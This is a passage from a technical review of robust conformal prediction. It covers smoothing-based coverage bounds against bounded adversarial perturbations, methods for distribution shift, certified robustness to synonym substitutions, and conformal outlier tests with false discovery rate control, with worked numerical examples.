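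### Deriving the score bound

Suppose the score lies between 0 and 1, the smoothing noise has standard deviation σ, and the clean image has an average score of p. We can calculate the largest average score that a change of length r could produce in five steps.

1. The noisy copies of the clean image form a Gaussian cloud around it. The copies of the altered image form the same cloud, shifted by r.
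2. The worst possible score function averages p over the first cloud and as much as possible over the second. It is therefore 1 where the second cloud is densest relative to the first, and 0 elsewhere.
3. The ratio of the two densities rises steadily in the direction of the shift, so the region where the score is 1 is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift.
4. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary normal variable. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the region holds a share p of the first cloud if the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) behind the clean image.
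5. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) + r behind the altered image, so the region holds a larger share of the second cloud:

worst score = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

For an average score of 0.80, a budget of 0.25 and smoothing of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.80) + 0.25/0.5) = Φ(0.84 + 0.50) = Φ(1.34) = 0.91. The method can use the same formula to raise its threshold. If 0.80 is the right threshold for clean images, raising it to 0.91 protects against any change of length 0.25.

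The next table shows how much larger the prediction set gets for a photograph whose average probabilities for ten animals are 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01.

| Budget | Threshold | Lowest probability admitted | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 9% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 3.3% | 6 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 10 |

Stronger smoothing slows this growth, because only the ratio of the budget r to the smoothing σ matters. With σ = 1 instead of 0.5, a budget of 0.25 raises the threshold only to 0.86. But the model then has to classify much noisier images, so its prediction sets are larger even before the threshold is raised. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports this trade-off in its experiments.

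### The cost of sampling

These methods cannot compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so they estimate it from a limited number of noisy copies. RSCP treated the estimate as exact, so its guarantee holds only as the number of copies goes to infinity. Yan and colleagues showed in 2024 that correcting for the sampling error makes RSCP return every label, according to Zargarbashi and Bojchevski. Yan and colleagues then made the prediction sets smaller with a new score and a special training procedure.

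Zargarbashi and Bojchevski propose a method called BinCP, which replaces the average score with a pass rate. A label passes on a noisy copy if the model's score in its favour (its probability, say) is at least τ, and the label enters the set if it passes on at least a share p of the copies. In their image experiments they fix p at 0.6 and choose the highest τ that still admits enough true labels in the calibration set. They then lower the required pass rate to allow for the attacker:

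new pass rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

With a budget of 0.25 and smoothing of 0.5, the required rate falls from 60% to 40%. The same calculation applies to all inputs, whereas earlier methods needed a separate bound for each calibration or test example. Pass rates also allow tighter confidence intervals than averages of a continuous score.

Too few copies can leave every label in the prediction set. Suppose there are 200 calibration images and 10 labels, so the method needs 210 estimates for each test image, and it allows a 1% chance that any of them is wrong. Each estimate then gets an error allowance of about 0.005%. If a label passes on none of 100 copies, its true pass rate could still be as high as 9.5% at that level of confidence. With a budget of 0.5 and smoothing of 0.25, a label needs a pass rate of only 4% to stay in the set, so the method can't rule out any label until it has about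 240 copies. More labels add more estimates, which raises the number of copies needed.

On CIFAR-10, BinCP needed only about 150 copies of each photograph to produce small prediction sets. CAS, a 2024 method that Zargarbashi and Bojchevski use as their main comparison, produced much larger sets with fewer than 2,000 copies. On ImageNet, with 2,000 copies and a 90% coverage target, CAS returned all 1,000 labels, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski compared the two methods at 85% instead. BinCP's gains are large, but 150 model runs per photograph is still a lot for most applications.

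The networks in these tests were trained on images with added Gaussian noise, so a comparison with standard conformal prediction should run both methods on the same network. It should also include smoothing without the raised threshold, because Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that coverage under attack declined more slowly for a smoothed model even without a certificate. Coverage for an unsmoothed model fell to nearly zero under very small perturbations.

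### One noisy copy per image

A later method, RCP1, from *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), adds noise only once to each calibration and test image, then runs ordinary split conformal prediction with a higher coverage target. For a guarantee of 1 − α, the target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ). A 90% guarantee with a perturbation budget of r = 0.25 and smoothing of σ = 0.5 requires a target of 96.3%.

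The proof applies the bound to coverage instead of to the score. For a given clean image and threshold, the set contains the true label for a share β of the noise draws. An attacker cannot reduce this share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ). Because β differs between images, the proof also has to show that the bound holds for average coverage across images, which follows from the bound being a convex function of β.

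For example, suppose β is 100% for half the images and 80% for the rest, giving 90% coverage on average. With a budget of 0.25 and smoothing of 0.5, the bounds for the two groups are 100% and 63%, which average 82%. Applying the formula to the 90% average gives 78%, which is a safe bound because it is lower than 82%.

RCP1's claim is weaker than BinCP's in one respect. If BinCP covers the clean image, it also covers every altered version within the budget, apart from the small allowance for sampling error. RCP1 covers altered images at the stated rate only on average over the smoothing noise. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could break the guarantee, so the system has to draw the noise after the image arrives. RCP1's sets also vary more from one run to the next.

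Zargarbashi and colleagues report that RCP1's sets are about as large as those of BinCP with 64 to 128 copies. With a large pipeline that removes noise before classifying, RCP1 needed under 3 minutes for 5,000 ImageNet photographs, while BinCP with 128 copies needed nearly 6 hours. They don't expect RCP1 to produce smaller sets than BinCP when computing time is unlimited.

Larger perturbation budgets require more calibration data as well as larger prediction sets. With a budget of 1 and smoothing of 0.5, guaranteeing 90% coverage requires a target of 99.95%. With fewer than about 1,900 calibration examples, the threshold is then infinite.

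### Bounds from the network itself

Some methods bound the score without smoothing. Formal verification tracks the range of possible pixel values through each layer of the network to get a range for the output. A Lipschitz network has a built-in limit L on how fast its output can change, so an input change of length r moves the output by at most L·r. If L is 1 and r is at most 0.02, a threshold of 0.80 on that output only has to rise to 0.82.

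Verification and Lipschitz methods both need one run per image, but verification also needs access to the network's weights, and Lipschitz methods need a network with a known Lipschitz bound. Jeary and colleagues used verification in 2024 with a budget of 0.02, and Massena and colleagues used Lipschitz networks in 2025 with similarly small budgets. At a budget of 0.02, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that BinCP's sets are half the size of those from verification. RCP1 also outperformed both approaches on CIFAR-10. The comparison between BinCP and verification uses different networks because verification currently works only on simpler ones, so part of BinCP's advantage may come from a better classifier.

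### Most perturbations

Protection against the worst change can be wasteful if the noise is accidental. Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, assume instead that a random change ε comes from a known distribution, and require

P(Y ∈ C(X + ε)) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is over inputs, labels and changes together.

Their method takes one quantile inside another. For a 90% target, the user might choose an outer level of 95%, which makes the inner level 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. With 99 calibration images and 20 random changes to each, the steps are:

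1. Compute the true label's score on all 20 versions of each image.
2. Take the 19th smallest of the 20 scores, since 0.947 × 20 is about 19.
3. Sort the 99 results and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

Roughly 95% of new images will then have at least 94.7% of their altered versions covered, so overall coverage is at least about 90% (0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90). Ghosh and colleagues prove the result for exact quantiles and analyse the error that comes from estimating them from a limited number of images and changes.

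If the only aim is 90% coverage on average, matched calibration is simpler, and its guarantee is exact for any number of images. The nested quantiles are more useful for keeping coverage high on most individual images, which an average doesn't ensure. They require a higher threshold, but in the CIFAR-100 tests by Ghosh and colleagues, the resulting sets were still smaller than those of RSCP, whose coverage was far above the target.

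Guaranteeing coverage under most changes to an input is much weaker than guaranteeing it under all of them. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. A random change of length 0.25 typically moves the image only 0.25/√150,528, or about 0.0006, in any particular direction, while an attacker can move it the full 0.25 in the most harmful direction, so even thousands of random draws will almost certainly miss the worst case.

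In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) attack the calibration images at a chosen strength and ask which attack strengths at test time keep coverage within a set tolerance of the target, for instance between 87% and 93% for a target of 90%. If each extra 0.01 of attack strength lowers coverage by 2 points, coverage stays within this 6-point band over a range of attack strengths 0.03 wide. Calibrating on stronger attacks moves the range upwards but doesn't widen it. A wider range requires a looser tolerance or a less sensitive model.

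Their theory is an approximation for small attacks, so it doesn't guarantee coverage for every change within a perturbation budget. The attack used for calibration also needs to resemble the one used at test time. In their experiments, both are one-step attacks that follow the model's gradient, and a more thorough search could find more damaging changes at the same attack strength.

### Every distribution within a distance

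The next group of methods limits how much the distribution of scores may change, without limiting the change to individual images. Long and colleagues describe work by Aolaritei and colleagues that uses the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows for both small changes to many scores and large changes to a few. Suppose clean and noisy scores can be paired so that noise raises the score by at most e in all but a share ρ of the pairs. For any threshold q,

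P(noisy score ≤ q + e) ≥ P(clean score ≤ q) − ρ.

A method can therefore guarantee coverage of 1 − α by taking the clean quantile at level 1 − α + ρ and adding e. If ρ is 5% and e is 0.10, the threshold for 90% coverage is the 95% quantile plus 0.10. If ρ exceeds α, no finite threshold guarantees this coverage.

The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far scores have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. Limiting this average to 0.02 still allows up to 20% of the scores to move by 0.10, or 5% by 0.40. A limit on the W∞ version is stricter because it caps the largest movement.

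The main difficulty is knowing the distance. In the invented scores from the previous section, 75% of clean photographs but only 50% of grainy ones had a score of 0.30 or less. If scores are spread evenly within each row of that table, 57% of the grainy ones are at or below 0.40. With e set to 0.10, ρ must therefore be at least 18%, the difference between 75% and 57%. This is more than the 10% error rate, so the set has to contain every label. A user who wrongly assumed a ρ of 5% would get a threshold of about 0.87, which covers 88% of the grainy photographs. This is close to the 90% target, but the guarantee doesn't apply because the assumed ρ is too small.

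Measuring the distance takes labelled noisy examples, which could be used for matched calibration instead. The approach therefore makes more sense when physical knowledge gives a bound on the shift, or when the labelled examples come from one setting and the method has to work in several similar ones.

Long and colleagues also ask for a stronger guarantee, in which coverage reaches the target for all but a small share of calibration sets, not just on average over them. Without noise, a method with a 90% target and 1,000 calibration scores would normally set its threshold at the 901st smallest score. To reach 90% coverage with at least 95% of calibration sets, it has to use the 916th. Correcting the level this way works for any distribution but can overshoot when high scores are sparse. Adding to the threshold directly may avoid this, but how much to add depends on features of the unknown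 distribution.

### Reweighting the clean examples

Under covariate shift, the relation between input and label stays the same but some inputs become more common. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that weights can restore coverage in this case. Each calibration example counts in proportion to

w(x) = (density of x at test time) / (density of x in calibration),

and the threshold becomes a weighted quantile. Suppose 80% of the calibration photographs were taken by day and 20% at night, but users send equal numbers of each. The day photographs get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the night photographs 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

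This works because the calibration set already contains night photographs. If it contains only clean photographs, weighting them cannot make up for the missing grainy ones. Estimated weights may hide this problem. For example, the grain detector from the previous section flags 98% of grainy photographs and 4% of clean ones. With 1,000 clean calibration photographs, the 40 that it wrongly flags get a weight of 24.5 each, and the other 960 get about 0.02 each. The 40 then carry 98% of the total weight, but they may just be photographs of gravel or fur, whose scores show little about how the model handles grain.

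Noise can also violate the other half of the assumption, that the probability of a label given the image stays the same. In sharp photographs, a shape with pointed ears might always be a deliberate silhouette of a cat, but in blurred ones the same shape may be a cat or a fox. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) point out in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that this probability may change when noise changes the appearance of each class, and that reweighting is then generally not enough.

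### Using unlabelled noisy inputs

Correia and Louizos choose weights differently, using optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance. Their total coverage gap is the difference between clean and noisy coverage, averaged over all targets from 0 to 100%. They prove that this gap is at most the Wasserstein distance between the clean and noisy score distributions times the highest density of the clean scores.

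For the invented photographs, the average movement is 0.15 and the highest density is 2.5, so the bound is 37 points. The actual total gap is about 14 points, but the gap at the 90% target, the one a user would care about, is 18 points. A small average gap therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap at the chosen target.

Computing the distance normally requires the true labels of the noisy images. Correia and Louizos avoid this by using the fact that the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all the labels. If a grainy photograph gets probabilities of 0.71 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.20 for fox, and a label's score is one minus its probability, the true label's score is between 0.29 and 0.91. These limits give a looser bound on the distance that can be computed without labels. The method then chooses the weights on the clean scores that minimize this bound.

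A second version replaces the limits with the scores of two random labels, one drawn uniformly and one drawn from the model's probabilities. It also worked well in practice, but the true scores may not lie between these two scores. Neither version guarantees the target coverage, because both reduce a bound on the loss that may still be large.

Pseudo-calibration treats the model's predictions on unlabelled noisy images as if they were the true labels. Predicted labels have the lowest scores, so the threshold comes out too low. Siahkali and colleagues prove that coverage is still at least

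1 − α − (loss on clean data) − (largest sensitivity of the score × size of the shift).

The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and between 0 and 1 for a right answer with a narrow lead. With a target of 80%, a loss of 0.15 and a last term of 0.10, the guaranteed coverage is 55%. The result assumes that the classes stay equally common and that the noise moves each class by a limited distance.

With their score, basic pseudo-calibration never returns more than one label, so its coverage can't exceed the model's accuracy. They therefore propose a second version that replaces the predicted label with a random one where the model is uncertain, which raises the threshold. They use labelled clean data to set how often this replacement happens. The next table gives some of their results for an 80% coverage target on images with a change in appearance and added noise. Each cell shows coverage and average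 set size.

| Images and noise strength | Clean calibration | Predicted labels | Some random labels | Labelled noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2.0 | 24%, 0.4 | 33%, 0.8 | 53%, 2.3 | 80%, 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 76%, 0.9 | 70%, 0.8 | 90%, 1.5 | 80%, 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 52%, 0.9 | 49%, 0.8 | 91%, 3.8 | 80%, 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30%, 0.8 | 29%, 0.8 | 78%, 4.8 | 80%, 5.1 |
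| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56%, 5.0 | 26%, 0.8 | 86%, 24.6 | 80%, 17.1 |

Using some random labels raised coverage a great deal, but the result varied from 53% to 91%. Calibrating on labelled noisy images reached the target coverage every time. Both methods use the same score, so the randomised version doesn't rank labels any better, and the sets in the last two columns were almost the same size at equal coverage. It does roughly estimate the right threshold without labels, which can still be worthwhile if labels are expensive.

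### Does benchmark noise fall within the budget?

A method with a budget of 0.25 does not guarantee coverage for an image changed by 0.26. Testers can check whether a change is within the budget by computing its length. Noise with standard deviation s on an image with d values has a length of about s√d before clipping. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388, and the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, with s = 0.08, has a length of about 31.

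| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | Length | Multiple of a 0.25 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| One white pixel turned black | 1.7 | 7 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 3.9 | 16 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.08 (ImageNet-C severity 1) | 31 | 124 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.38 (ImageNet-C severity 5) | 147 | 590 |

Even rounding the pixel values exceeds the budget. On a 32 × 32 colour image, which has only 3,072 values, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 still has a length of 5.5, or 22 times the budget. The budgets of 0.02 used with formal verification are smaller still. Raising the budget to 31 wouldn't work, because with smoothing of 0.5 the score bound would be so close to 1 that every prediction set would contain every label.

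Smoothing methods may nevertheless do well on benchmark noise. A method that smooths with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 adds far more noise than ImageNet-C does at severity 1, where the standard deviation is 0.08. The variances of independent noise add, so the total standard deviation on a noisy photograph is √(0.5² + 0.08²) = 0.506 before any clipping. A network trained with noise of 0.5 is unlikely to respond very differently to 0.506. At severity 5 the total is 0.63, a more serious change.

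Good coverage on mild grain is therefore an empirical finding about smoothing and noise training. Coverage would probably be much the same with a budget of zero, which a tester can check by running that version. Poor coverage on the same grain wouldn't refute the theorem, because the grain is outside the budget. Testing the claim requires a separate search for each method to find the most harmful change of length 0.25 or less. If coverage under that attack falls below the target by more than chance allows, the likely cause is a programming error or calibration data that don't match the clean test data. Coverage above the target doesn't prove the guarantee, since a better search might find more harmful changes, but the guarantee has its own mathematical proof.

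Benchmark noise satisfies the assumption of the nested-quantile method if the tester alters the calibration images by the same random rule. For methods based on score distances, the size of the change to an image doesn't matter, but the tester needs labelled noisy images to measure how far the scores moved. For each method and severity, a report can state whether the noise was inside the method's coverage claim, outside it, or impossible to classify.

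### Guarantees for listed synonyms

Researchers working on text give each word a list of permitted replacements, because Euclidean length isn't a useful way to limit changes to words. They then check whether any combination of replacements can change the model's answer. If 12 words in a review each have 8 alternatives, the review has 9¹², or about 280 billion, versions. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, report a median of 10³¹ versions per film review in the IMDB dataset, which is too many to try.

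Their method tracks ranges of values through the network, much as formal verification does for images. For each number in a word's embedding, it records the lowest and highest value over the permitted replacements. It then computes the range that each layer could produce. For example, suppose a toy model adds one number per word and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. If the numbers for "superb" and its synonyms range from 0.6 to 0.9, and those for "drags" and its synonyms range from −0.5 to −0.3, the total is between 0.1 and 0.6, so the answer is positive for every combination.

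In a real network these ranges quickly become too wide to be informative, so Jia and colleagues train the model to keep them narrow. Their models were 75% accurate on IMDB when the replacements were chosen to do the most damage, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on randomly altered reviews. Each word's list has up to eight near neighbours, taken from an embedding that places words with opposite meanings far apart. A language model also removes replacements that make the text much less probable.

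Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, apply smoothing to words. Their model classifies many versions of a text in which random related words replace the originals, and returns the most common answer. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the pool of random replacements for that position changes slightly. Let o₁, o₂ and so on be the smallest share of the pool that each word has in common with any of its synonyms. The share of votes for any label can then change by at most

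1 − o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × …,

and the answer is certain to survive if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice this amount. For a review of 25 words that each share 98% of their pool, the limit is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or 40 points. A 90% to 10% vote has a lead of 80 points and just passes. With 26 such words it would fail.

Unlike the range method, this one treats the model as a black box, so it works with BERT. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews, meaning the answer was right and no permitted replacement could change it. On Amazon reviews, using a simpler network, they certified only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for the range method. More recently, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) used *growth bound matrices*, which limit how fast each output can change with each input number, and reported 84.3% on IMDB. Such figures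 are hard to compare between papers because the networks and synonym lists differ, and a shorter list makes certification easier.

These results certify single predictions. The certified accuracy of 87% was measured on one test set, and a user can't set the rate to 95%. For the remaining 13% of reviews, the method provides no set of alternative labels. Conformal prediction would let the user choose the rate and return a second label when one isn't enough.

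The two approaches can be combined fairly easily. BinCP accepts other kinds of smoothing, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also tested it on yes-or-no features of documents in a citation network, limiting how many features an attacker could switch on or off. For text, a label could pass or fail on each random version of a review, and the vote limit of Ye and colleagues would cap how far an attacker could shift the pass rate. If clean calibration requires a pass rate of 60% and the limit for a particular review is 40 points, a label would need to pass on only 20% of the versions to enter the set. The limit depends on the text, so it would have to be calculated for each review. In long reviews with many replaceable words, it could approach 100 points, and the set would then contain every label.

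Any such guarantee would cover only replacements on the list. Bouri and Saoud criticise most certified defences for assuming that the attacker uses the same list as the defender. Testers who make noisy text have the same problem, because typos and random words are normally outside the list, and WordNet may include synonyms that an embedding-based list lacks. Testers can use the log of replacements to count the test texts that satisfy the assumption. If each replacement has a 70% chance of being on the method's list, independently of the others, the guarantee covers only 17% of texts with five replacements.

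## What conformal outlier tests guarantee

Conformal methods can limit how often an outlier detector flags ordinary inputs by mistake, although coverage guarantees can't apply to the outliers themselves. The limit applies only to inputs like those in the calibration set, which usually excludes noisy ones.

### The conformal p-value

Take any outlier score that is higher for stranger inputs, such as the Mahalanobis distance. Compute it for n ordinary calibration inputs and for the new input, and call the new input's score S. The conformal p-value is

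p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least S) / (n + 1),

and the tester flags the input if p is at most α. For example, suppose nine calibration photographs have scores of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 15. A bridge with a score of 18 gets a p-value of 1/10, and a dog with a score of 8 gets 4/10, because three calibration scores are higher.

The proof uses the same ranking argument as split conformal prediction. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs and there are no ties, its p-value is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. The chance that the p-value is at most α is therefore no more than α. Ties can only raise p-values, which makes false alarms rarer.

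This argument doesn't involve outliers, so the test isn't guaranteed to catch any. If the score were a random number, a 5% test would flag 5% of ordinary inputs and 5% of outliers. The Mahalanobis detector that accepted every plain black image in an earlier section would also accept them in this test, and the guarantee would still hold.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that someone with a single calibration set may want a stronger guarantee. The true false alarm rate varies from one set to the next, as coverage does. With n calibration inputs and a target rate of α, its relative spread is about 1/√(nα), so keeping the true rate close to a low target requires many inputs. With 1,600 inputs and a target of 1%, the true rate has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

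Bates and colleagues therefore propose raising the p-values so that, for 90% of calibration sets, the false alarm rate stays within the target at every threshold. With 1,000 calibration inputs, one version of this adjustment raises a p-value from 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The higher p-values make outliers harder to detect.

### Testing many inputs at once

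When outliers are rare, most flags can be wrong even at a false alarm rate of 5%. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected share of ordinary inputs among those flagged, counting the share as zero if nothing is flagged. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For m inputs and a target FDR of q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m.
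3. Flag the inputs with the k smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

The original proof assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that this set determines how every test score converts to a p-value. If its scores happen to be low, all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of two ordinary inputs have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration inputs, or about 0.01 when n is 99.

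Even this small correlation can invalidate some tests. Fisher's method tests whether a batch contains any outliers by adding the logarithms of the p-values. With m test inputs and n calibration inputs, the correlation multiplies the variance of the sum by about 1 + m/n. If there are three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, the variance is about four times as large and the standard deviation about twice as large. A test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time then raises them 20.5% of the time.

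The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure avoids this problem because it remains valid when p-values are positively dependent, meaning they tend to rise and fall together. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have this property, provided that the ordinary test inputs are independent of each other and of the calibration data. The FDR is then at most q times the share of ordinary inputs in the batch.

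*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that the FDR is an expected value, so controlling it doesn't limit the share of false flags in a particular batch. If a detector flags nothing in nine out of ten batches and flags only ordinary inputs in the tenth, its FDR is 10%.

Bates and colleagues tested a standard detector, the isolation forest, on seven datasets. They made 10% of each test set outliers and aimed for an FDR of 20%, using a variant of the procedure that also estimates the share of ordinary inputs. The table gives results for five of the datasets. Each simulated user had different training and calibration data, and the third column shows the FDR that one in ten users exceeded.

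| Dataset | Average FDR | FDR exceeded by 1 in 10 users | Outliers caught | Outliers caught with adjusted p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI (object images) | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Credit card fraud | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

The average FDR stayed close to or below the target on every dataset, while the share of outliers caught ranged from none to nearly all. The adjusted p-values kept the FDR at or below 20.2% for nine in ten users on all five datasets, but on Digits they reduced the number of detections by more than three quarters.

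### Why 99 calibration inputs may flag nothing

With 99 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 1/100, however strange the input. If a tester checks 1,000 photographs at a target FDR of 10%, flagging k of them requires the k-th smallest p-value to be at most 0.1 × k/1,000 = 0.0001k. Since every p-value is at least 0.01, k must be at least 100, so the procedure flags either no photographs or at least 100. It could flag 100 if they all have a p-value of 0.01, or 200 if they all have p-values of 0.02 or less.

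If 50 of the photographs are bridges that score above every calibration photograph, they all get a p-value of 0.01, as do about 10 of the 950 animals on average. With only about 60 photographs at that p-value, the procedure usually flags nothing, even though the score separates bridges from animals very well. In about 0.6% of runs, at least 50 animals also get a p-value of 0.01. The procedure then flags them along with the bridges, so at least half of its flags are wrong.

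The smallest number of inputs that the procedure can flag is m/(q(n + 1)), rounded up.

| Calibration inputs | Smallest p-value | Fewest flags possible among 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 199 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 1 |

With 199 calibration photographs, the 50 bridges would be enough, but a single bridge among 1,000 photographs would require 9,999 calibration photographs. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) likewise finds that calibration set size is most limiting when outliers are rare.

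Adding randomness is one way around the minimum p-value. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, study a method that replaces each p-value with a random number from the gap just below it, so that 0.01 becomes a random number between 0 and 0.01. The FDR guarantee still holds if each input gets its own independent draw. But if 60 of the 1,000 photographs share the smallest p-value, the paper's formulas give a 60% chance of flagging anything and an average of only about three flags, chosen at random from the 60.

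Giving the smallest draws to the highest scores breaks the guarantee, even though it looks like an improvement. In a simulation that Deng and Fu designed to show this, the FDR rose from about 2.5% to between 31% and 36%, against a target of 5%. They conclude that randomness doesn't generally replace a larger calibration set.

### Empty sets as "none of these classes"

Another approach tests the input against each class separately and treats an empty prediction set as "none of these classes". *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) estimates how densely each class's examples are packed around the input in feature space. A label enters the set if this density is above a threshold that a share 1 − α of the class's held-out examples pass, so the set is empty when the input is unusual for every class.

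This makes more sense than reading an empty LAC set the same way, because LAC sets are most likely to be empty when the probabilities are equal, and Hechtlinger and colleagues argue that a set should then contain every label. Unlike LAC's probabilities, densities don't have to sum to one, so an image of a bridge can have a low density for cat, dog and fox at once.

The guarantee now holds within each class. A photograph of a cat can get an empty set only if the method rejects the label "cat", which happens for at most a fraction α of cat photographs. As with p-values, the guarantee does not cover outliers. On ImageNet, Hechtlinger and colleagues got empty sets for all 100 images of pure random noise with α at 1%, and for all 11 Jackson Pollock paintings they tried with α at 50%. However, with α at 50%, 25.2% of ordinary photographs also got an empty set, so the paintings are much weaker evidence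 than the random noise.

Detection can vary widely even when coverage is the same. In a simulation with two classes, Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, compared three scores that all gave about 95% coverage. Prediction sets were empty for 46% of outliers when based on density, 20% when based on an ordinary classifier, and 84% with their own method, BCOPS. BCOPS trains a classifier to separate each known class from a batch of unlabelled test inputs, so it can learn what the outliers in that batch look like.

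They also trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested on all ten digits. BCOPS rejected the new digits best, but did slightly worse than the ordinary classifier's sets on the known ones. Its main disadvantage is that it needs the batch of test inputs in advance. A comparison should give the other detectors the same unlabelled inputs or state that BCOPS had extra information.

### Why noisy ordinary inputs raise the alarm

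Conformal outlier tests check whether an input comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, not whether one of the task's labels applies to it. If the calibration data are clean photographs, a grainy photo of a cat comes from a different distribution, so the test is correct to flag it. But flagging it is a mistake for someone who only wants to find images that none of the labels fit, such as photos of bridges.

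The FDR guarantee has the same problem. Suppose the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags 10 clean animal photographs, 60 grainy ones and 30 photographs of bridges. Only the clean animal photographs count as false discoveries, so the share of false discoveries is 10%, but 70% of the flagged photographs show an animal that the task has a label for.

Noise can produce empty sets for a similar reason. Each class's density threshold comes from clean photographs, and grain can move the features of a cat photo away from those of every clean cat without moving them closer to those of a dog or a fox. LAC sets on ImageNet-C were also empty more often at higher severity, but this happened because the probabilities spread out.

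The nearest evidence in *Cautious Deep Learning* comes from attacks on 200 photographs that a network had classified correctly. Some attacks altered the photographs to push the network towards a randomly chosen wrong label. With a coverage target of 50%, one of these attacks produced mostly empty prediction sets. None contained the original label, and 1.5% contained the attacker's label. Attacks that aimed for any wrong label needed smaller changes, and about half of the sets still contained the original label, in line with the target.

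Hechtlinger and colleagues count the empty sets as a strength, since a warning is better than a confident wrong answer. That is fair when the change makes the classifier wrong. But if the classifier still labels a grainy cat correctly, an empty set discards a correct answer. Random grain is also much less harmful than a deliberately chosen change of the same size, so these attacks don't show how often ordinary noise produces empty sets.

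BCOPS may be especially sensitive to noise. Guan and Tibshirani model the test inputs as a mixture of the known classes and outliers, with no separate category for degraded members of a known class. If the unlabelled batch contains many grainy animal photographs and the labelled photographs are all clean, the classifier can learn to treat grain as a sign of an outlier.

### Outliers in the calibration data

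Calibration sets often contain a few unnoticed outliers, such as a photograph labelled "cat" that shows only an empty window sill. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that this usually makes the test too cautious. With n₀ ordinary inputs and n₁ outliers in the calibration set,

false alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F),

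where F is the expected share of calibration outliers that score at or below the test's threshold.

For example, suppose a calibration set contains 970 ordinary photographs and 30 outliers, with α at 5%. If all 30 outliers score above the threshold, F is 0 and the false alarm rate is at most 2.1%. Counting gives the same bound. The test flags a new photograph only if at most 49 calibration scores are above its own. Since 30 of those scores belong to outliers, at most 19 can belong to ordinary photographs, so a new ordinary photograph must rank among the top 20 of 971, counting itself. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more outliers.

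Contamination can raise the false alarm rate only if the outliers tend to score low, as plain black images might. If all 30 scored below the threshold, F would be 1 and the limit would rise only from 5% to 5.15%. A small amount of contamination is therefore a much greater threat to detection than to the false alarm guarantee.

Deleting the highest calibration scores to remove outliers can push the false alarm rate above its target, because some of those scores belong to ordinary inputs. If all 1,000 scores come from ordinary inputs, deleting the top 30 raises the false alarm rate of a 5% test to 7.8%. Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, which has people label the highest-scoring inputs, 50 in most of their tests, and deletes only the real outliers. The supporting theory requires at most α(n + 1) labels, though the method also worked with more.

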